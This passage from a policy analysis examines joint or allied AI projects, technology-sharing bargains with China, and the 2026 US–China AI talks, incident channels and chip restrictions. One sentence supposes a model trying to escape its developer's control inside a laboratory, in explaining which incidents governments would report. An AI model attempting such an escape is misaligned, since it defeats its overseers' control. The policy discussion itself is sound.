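None of these measures would stop a departing country from immediately using the current model, perhaps for cyberattacks. The best protection is for the remaining partners to have the same model and enough chips to run it for their own defence. OpenSeek would probably provide this protection because each country would have its own version, but having its own version would also make it easy for a country to leave with a copy.

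The United States would be the partner best placed to leave the allied projects. Belfield would put all the main clusters on American soil. Forethought would put half there, and an American company would probably do the work. If the United States left, the allies could withhold Dutch chip-making machines or Japanese materials, but it could keep using the chips it already had.

### Secret projects and the right to use the results

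A joint US–China laboratory would make it harder for either country to win a race in general AI, because a secret national team would have to overtake a laboratory with most of both countries' money and talent. But the team could start from the laboratory's latest model.

Suppose the United States and China each have 100 chips, give 80 to a joint laboratory and hide 20. The laboratory would have 160 chips, so a secret team in either country, with an eighth as many, could not easily train a better model from scratch. But the team might still have more than enough chips to adapt the shared model for breaking into computer networks or designing weapons.

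The race could therefore move from building the best model to finding the best military uses for it. The national versions in OpenSeek would make that military work easy to hide, since each country would have a legitimate reason to keep changing its own version. Intelsat had a similar limit, because its members shared a commercial network while their armed forces built separate, classified satellites.

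A joint project might expose some cheating. American and Chinese researchers would know one another's abilities, and each side would notice if the other's best people suddenly went home. Goldstein and Salib also want ideas to spread between the two countries, which would make it harder for either to keep a breakthrough to itself.

A joint laboratory has an advantage over a pause because the honest side keeps making progress. But the partners would start level, so even a small secret improvement would put one ahead, as in Gan's model of a pause between equals. OpenSeek would therefore reduce the reward for cheating but still need most of the inspections that a pause requires.

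### A single site that China could inspect

Concentrating frontier training in one place could make an allied project easier to verify. Belfield points out that the partners would have to tell one another when a training run would begin, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. They could share some of this information with China without revealing how the model worked. A large training run anywhere else in the member states would be a warning sign, as a uranium mine outside international control would have been under the 1946 plan.

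Allies could also make a surprise attack less likely, because an American president would find it hard to prepare one without their noticing. This reassurance is weaker in Belfield's version than in Forethought's, because under Belfield's the allies would have no vote and the system would be in the United States.

Spreading the data centres across several countries, as Forethought proposes, would make it harder for Washington to seize the whole project and would give Chinese inspectors more places to check. In Belfield's version, American security agencies would run the site and would be reluctant to let those inspectors in.

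Belfield's plan creates another difficulty by leaving agreements with adversaries until last, after the project has absorbed other Western developers and perhaps become the only buyer of the most advanced chips. China would then be negotiating when its position was weakest. An offer of inspections during the pilot project would be more convincing, because China could still respond if the United States broke its word.

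China's reaction to Pax Silica, a much looser arrangement, suggests how it might see an allied AI project. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. After a summit in June 2026, it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which also notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding and centred on the United States. Jacob Helberg, the American official who presented Pax Silica at the Hudson Institute, described secure supply chains as part of winning the AI race.

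In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting these supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry replied that countries should not form exclusive blocs in AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The same state-run newspaper accused the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

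State media are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, but the complaint would be much better founded against a project that bought up the best chips and cut off trade with countries that trained their own models. Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened.

China has said it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Forethought judged a UN-led project more legitimate but less feasible, partly because the Security Council could block it.

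The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but Intersputnik remained tiny. The Soviet Union was behind in satellite communications and had less need for an international network because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. China has far more reason and ability to compete in AI than the Soviet Union had in satellite communications.

### Pooling private companies by contract

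States could join Intelsat without owning their satellite companies. The United States took part through the Communications Satellite Corporation, which describes itself in COMSAT (1978) as privately owned. The president appointed only three of the corporation's 15 directors, yet it managed the whole system at first and hired other companies to develop the technology. Other countries could also take part through companies. Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) records that the Philippine government joined one of the two founding agreements and a Philippine satellite corporation joined the other.

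Forethought proposes a joint project that would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models.

Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would start a long legal fight.

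A contract does not stop other companies from competing with the project. If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged into OpenSeek, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers would remain outside it, and one of them might build a better model. Forethought's draft would therefore forbid members from using more than 10^27 operations to train a model without the project's permission. Governments could enforce that limit on private companies through licences.

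Foreign partners would also need protection from the contractor's government. The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 showed how quickly Washington could cut off an ally that depended on an American company. A treaty would have to limit that power, which nationalising the company would increase.

State ownership could make it simpler to contribute weights and patents, because there would be no private shareholders to pay. But a state developer that also did secret military work would be harder to merge with a foreign one. In OpenSeek's case, two mostly civilian companies would probably be easier to combine than two government laboratories.

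### Technology in return for restraint

China could benefit from a project without joining it. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. *The IAEA Solution* bases the central bargain in its model of technology races on this treaty.

Sharing AI technology can persuade a follower to stop racing when money would not. Suppose the leader is at level 10, the follower is at level 7, and the leader gains one level a year. If the leader pays the follower to stop, the gap grows from three levels to eight in five years. The follower is then too far behind to restart the race, so the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and refuses the deal. If the leader instead shares enough technology to keep the gap at three levels, the follower can still threaten to race if the sharing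 stops.

This also helps explain why the bargain depends on the size of the gap. If the follower is too far behind, its threat to race is weak and the leader has little reason to share. If the two are almost level, the follower may prefer to try to win. In the model, neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better than many people expected. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have, though American promises to defend allies also explain some of this restraint. Some researchers think the civilian nuclear help provided under the treaty spread knowledge useful for weapons.

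That danger is greater with AI because the same model can do medical research and plan a cyberattack. Belfield compares the central project to a plant that makes uranium fuel and sends it to inspected power stations. But turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes a large industrial plant, while anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove many of its safeguards. Belfield would therefore monitor the licensed bodies that received weights, to stop them from copying the model or training it for dangerous tasks.

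Access over the internet would be safer for the country sharing the model but worth less to the recipient. Under Forethought's proposal, countries that stopped frontier training would get restricted access, a share of the profits and a promise that AI would not be used against their sovereignty. The proposal sets aside 10 per cent of the project for these countries, and China's share, based on its population, would be just under 1 per cent of the whole. While China relied on this access, it would fall further behind in training its own models, and the project could cut it off in a day. By the logic of *The IAEA Solution*, China would lose the threat that made the other side keep its promises.

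A different version would give China the weights of older models on a fixed schedule, perhaps a year after the project finished them. *The IAEA Solution* similarly suggests that the leader hand over all its research up to a certain date. China could keep what it had received if relations broke down, and the gap would stay about the same. But China would need enough chips to run the models, which American export controls restrict, and the United States would have to accept that China could use year-old models for military purposes. Even then, China would be agreeing to stay a year behind, as non-nuclear states agreed to do without the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China already had nuclear weapons when that treaty was signed, and was one of the five countries allowed to keep them.

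## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

The official US–China talks have dealt with much smaller matters than a pause or a joint laboratory. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should discuss AI's risks and benefits, and that each side should have a way to warn the other about serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit the training of any model.

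Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### From nuclear weapons to private models

The nuclear commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision ...". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva that May, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

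AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The two governments also agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

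The protocol would have reached further into private companies' business than the nuclear pledge did. But it does not appear in China's official list of results from the September summit, and neither side seems to have published a text.

Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain about the promise of the new channels. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and credited the summit with moving AI into a more practical framework for talks. But relations were not warm, and Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

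### Two official texts from Washington

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). They had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier, so this was the first dialogue only within the trade talks. Trade negotiators already met often, so AI was easy to add to their agenda, but this also meant that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt the AI talks.

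Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day. The White House published its account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published China's in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical passages on AI from the two governments. Each describes a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

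The two countries differ most clearly on what to call the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and China calls them the AI Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over whether to build superintelligence. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China's own text kept "AI".

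The texts also differ slightly on timing. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while China expected it "in" November.

The Chinese list adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

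Trump had not wanted much more from the talks. On the day they took place, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026)). He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

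### What each side would report

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the incident channel as a way for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Berkowitz had noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

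A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to announce in advance any test of a missile that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country.

Without rules of that kind, each government will decide for itself what to report. Suppose that reporting an AI accident does a government 6 units of harm, through embarrassment and clues about what its systems can do. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will mistake the accident for an attack, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is 10 units, so the government reports. If the chance is only 2 per cent, the expected harm falls to 2 units and the government stays silent.

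The two governments are therefore most likely to use the channel to report accidents whose effects have already reached the other country. If a model tried to escape its developer's control inside a closed laboratory, the rival might learn something more important from the incident, but the developer's government would have less reason to report it.

A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report one. If the model belongs to a private company, the company may know first and have reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of lawsuits or a falling share price. State ownership could help the government find out sooner, but it would also make the incident the government's own failure, which officials might be even less willing to admit to a rival.

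China's record with crisis lines is discouraging. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before they face an emergency.

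### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The published Chinese accounts are more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. A longer Korean-language report, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or a session of the new AI dialogue, and it uses the term "SI" only when reporting Trump's remarks.

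Xi's words are consistent with what Bessent described but do not confirm it. Neither government has published a text, so the claim that they reached a military understanding rests on Bessent's account.

That account also leaves the scope of the promise unclear. In the same interview Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin unless a human is involved. A rule for "any" military decision could forbid a warship's guns from firing automatically at incoming missiles, as several navies' guns already can. A rule only about launching major operations would allow such automatic fire, and would also let AI choose targets once a human had ordered the operation to begin.

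The word "involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised over nuclear weapons. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved, but may have little control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

### Whether states agree first on what they own

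If direct command makes a deal easier, two states should first agree about the weapons and armed forces they run themselves. Companies' models should come last, because each government would have to make private firms obey. The commitments up to early December 2026 seem at first to follow that order:

| What it governs | Commitment | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and armed forces | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments |
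| Weapons and armed forces | Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's account |
| Communication between governments | AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments |
| Communication between governments | Memorandum on military crisis communication (promised in September 2026) | Both governments, but not yet concluded |
| Use and testing of companies' models | Practices to keep strong models from non-state actors (May 2026) | American account |
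| Use and testing of companies' models | Exchange of methods for testing models before release (November 2026) | Bessent expected it |
| Training of frontier models | None | |

The rival explanation is that the two governments agree on whatever requires the least change from them, and that each promised the other something it already intended to do. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi has spent years tightening his personal control over China's armed forces, so he is unlikely to want a machine to make that decision either.

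Sorting the commitments by cost as well as ownership helps to separate the two explanations:

| | Cheap promises | Costly promises |
|---|---|---|
| What states run themselves | Human control over nuclear use; human involvement in major operations | None, such as a limit on warheads or military AI |
| What companies run | Exchange of testing methods; practices to keep models from criminals and terrorists | None, such as a limit on training |

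The size of the concession explains the pattern better than ownership does. If ownership were decisive, the top row would include large concessions as well as small ones, and the bottom row would be empty. But no treaty between the two governments limits the number of warheads, even though both fully control their nuclear arsenals. They have also discussed small concessions on models owned by companies.

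The evidence is thin, since there are only a few commitments and some rest on one official's word. The promises about companies' models are also vaguer than the nuclear one, which fits the ownership explanation. Government control might still be necessary for a demanding deal, but not sufficient. The Cold War missile treaties covered weapons that both governments controlled, but the chemical weapons treaty placed real burdens on private companies through national laws.

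The nuclear promise can still be useful even though it requires little of either side. Neither side gains much by breaking it, so it may last without inspectors, who could hardly examine a rival's nuclear command system anyway. Human involvement in ordinary combat is harder to promise, because an army that lets machines decide may act faster than one that waits for people. If the Shenzhen understanding covers every military decision, keeping it could slow each side's forces, and both could be tempted to break it. If it covers only decisions to launch major operations, it is much closer to what commanders would do anyway.

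### Chip restrictions before the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new measures extend to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier.

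The summit went ahead despite the restrictions. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. China also had a reason to keep the relationship calm, since the two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

Still, the timing could make a larger bargain less attractive to China. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing hoped to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. If talking to Washington does not bring relief from those controls, Beijing has less reason to offer anything in return. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the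 thaw.

Bessent argued that competition would not affect the promise about military decisions. That is probably right for a promise that requires little sacrifice. It would be much harder to keep chips out of a negotiation about training, because a country's chip supply largely determines what it can train.

The restrictions give the United States leverage only if it is willing to lift them. Suppose they do China 30 units of harm, and a limit on training frontier models would do it 20. China would accept the limit if the United States lifted the restrictions. If Chinese factories improve until the restrictions do only 15 units of harm, China would reject the same offer. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind.

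More chips may be the concession China wants most, but they would also let it catch up faster if it cheated on a later pause, as in Gan's model. That could make a pause harder to enforce. The United States could instead offer chips in inspected data centres, but China would then depend on American permission to use them.

Control over chip exports may be the US government's strongest bargaining asset, and the government has not needed to own Nvidia to use it. Export law already lets officials block sales, and foreign governments can see them doing it.

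### China's record on arms control

Chinese officials have long argued that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should disarm first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council again put the main responsibility for disarmament on the two largest nuclear powers.

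This argument has some merit while the arsenals are so unequal. A state with few weapons also has more to lose from inspections that reveal where they are. But China is catching up. The Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia have since ended a three-way summit with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, according to Ng's newspaper, the Straits Times. These calls commit nobody to a number, but China had previously refused even to join such talks.

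The same reasoning could apply to AI. If China sees itself as the weaker side, it may regard a freeze on training as a way to make the American lead permanent. It has more to gain from rules against using that lead. In a 2021 position paper on military AI submitted to the United Nations, China urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage and called for weapons to remain under human control.

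However, China defines an unacceptable weapon narrowly. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. If China reads the Shenzhen understanding the same way, a switch that lets a human stop the weapon might be enough to comply.

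China has accepted intrusive rules in some treaties. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention and lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. But the US State Department has repeatedly questioned whether China has fully accounted for its past biological weapons work.

The AI commitments more closely resemble an informal promise from 2015, when Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Such attacks on American firms seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. China denied it, and the two countries had no agreed way to settle the facts.

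China has also used arms control talks to protest other issues, suspending nuclear consultations with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi again warned that Taiwan could cause serious trouble in the relationship, so China could suspend the AI dialogue too. But Beijing has reasons to keep it going. Soon after the September summit, China described talks with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

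### What to ask for next

American policy analysts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. The Brookings Institution favours modest technical exchange. The Center for American Progress wants talks about the pace of AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations would combine pressure on China with a narrow dialogue. The writers Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control.

Technical exchange fits best with what the governments have already accepted. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which neither country has to own or restrict its developers to do. A shared test would also give later negotiators a common measure of what a model can do. But tests for dangerous abilities can reveal a country's own dangerous abilities. Former US officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances,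 risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those remarks too, and may respond by sending delegates who know very little.

Talks about the pace of AI development address the danger that most worries supporters of a pause. The US government could not yet carry out its side of an agreement to slow down, because it has no general legal power to stop a training run. While Congress considered a licensing law, the two governments could still discuss what would justify slowing down and what evidence each would need from the other. But even this is unlikely soon, because Trump wants to leave the subject where it is.

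American policy in 2026 is closest to pressure with a narrow dialogue. Bessent's view that China talks because it is behind would support this approach, as would Xi's continued meetings with Trump despite the chip restrictions. It could keep producing easy promises for some time. But if Washington refuses ever to bargain over its lead, China has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve it. A growing American lead could also frighten China, and most theories of preventive war are based on that kind of fear.

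The case against AI arms control is strongest where cheating would be hard to detect and would quickly give the cheater an advantage. For those reasons, a promise never to let AI choose targets would be a poor basis for American security, especially after the dispute over the 2015 hacking agreement. The case is weaker against a crisis channel, because a country loses little if the other side ignores it. It is also weaker against a limit on large data centres, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can confirm that a human chose a target.

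A sensible next step would be for the two governments to define what they have already promised, by publishing a joint text of the Shenzhen understanding and a short list of incidents that each must report within a fixed number of hours. They could do both under their existing powers, without giving up chips or stopping a model. The Miami meeting was expected to deal mainly with tariffs and the trade truce, and as of early December neither side had announced an AI agreement to sign there.
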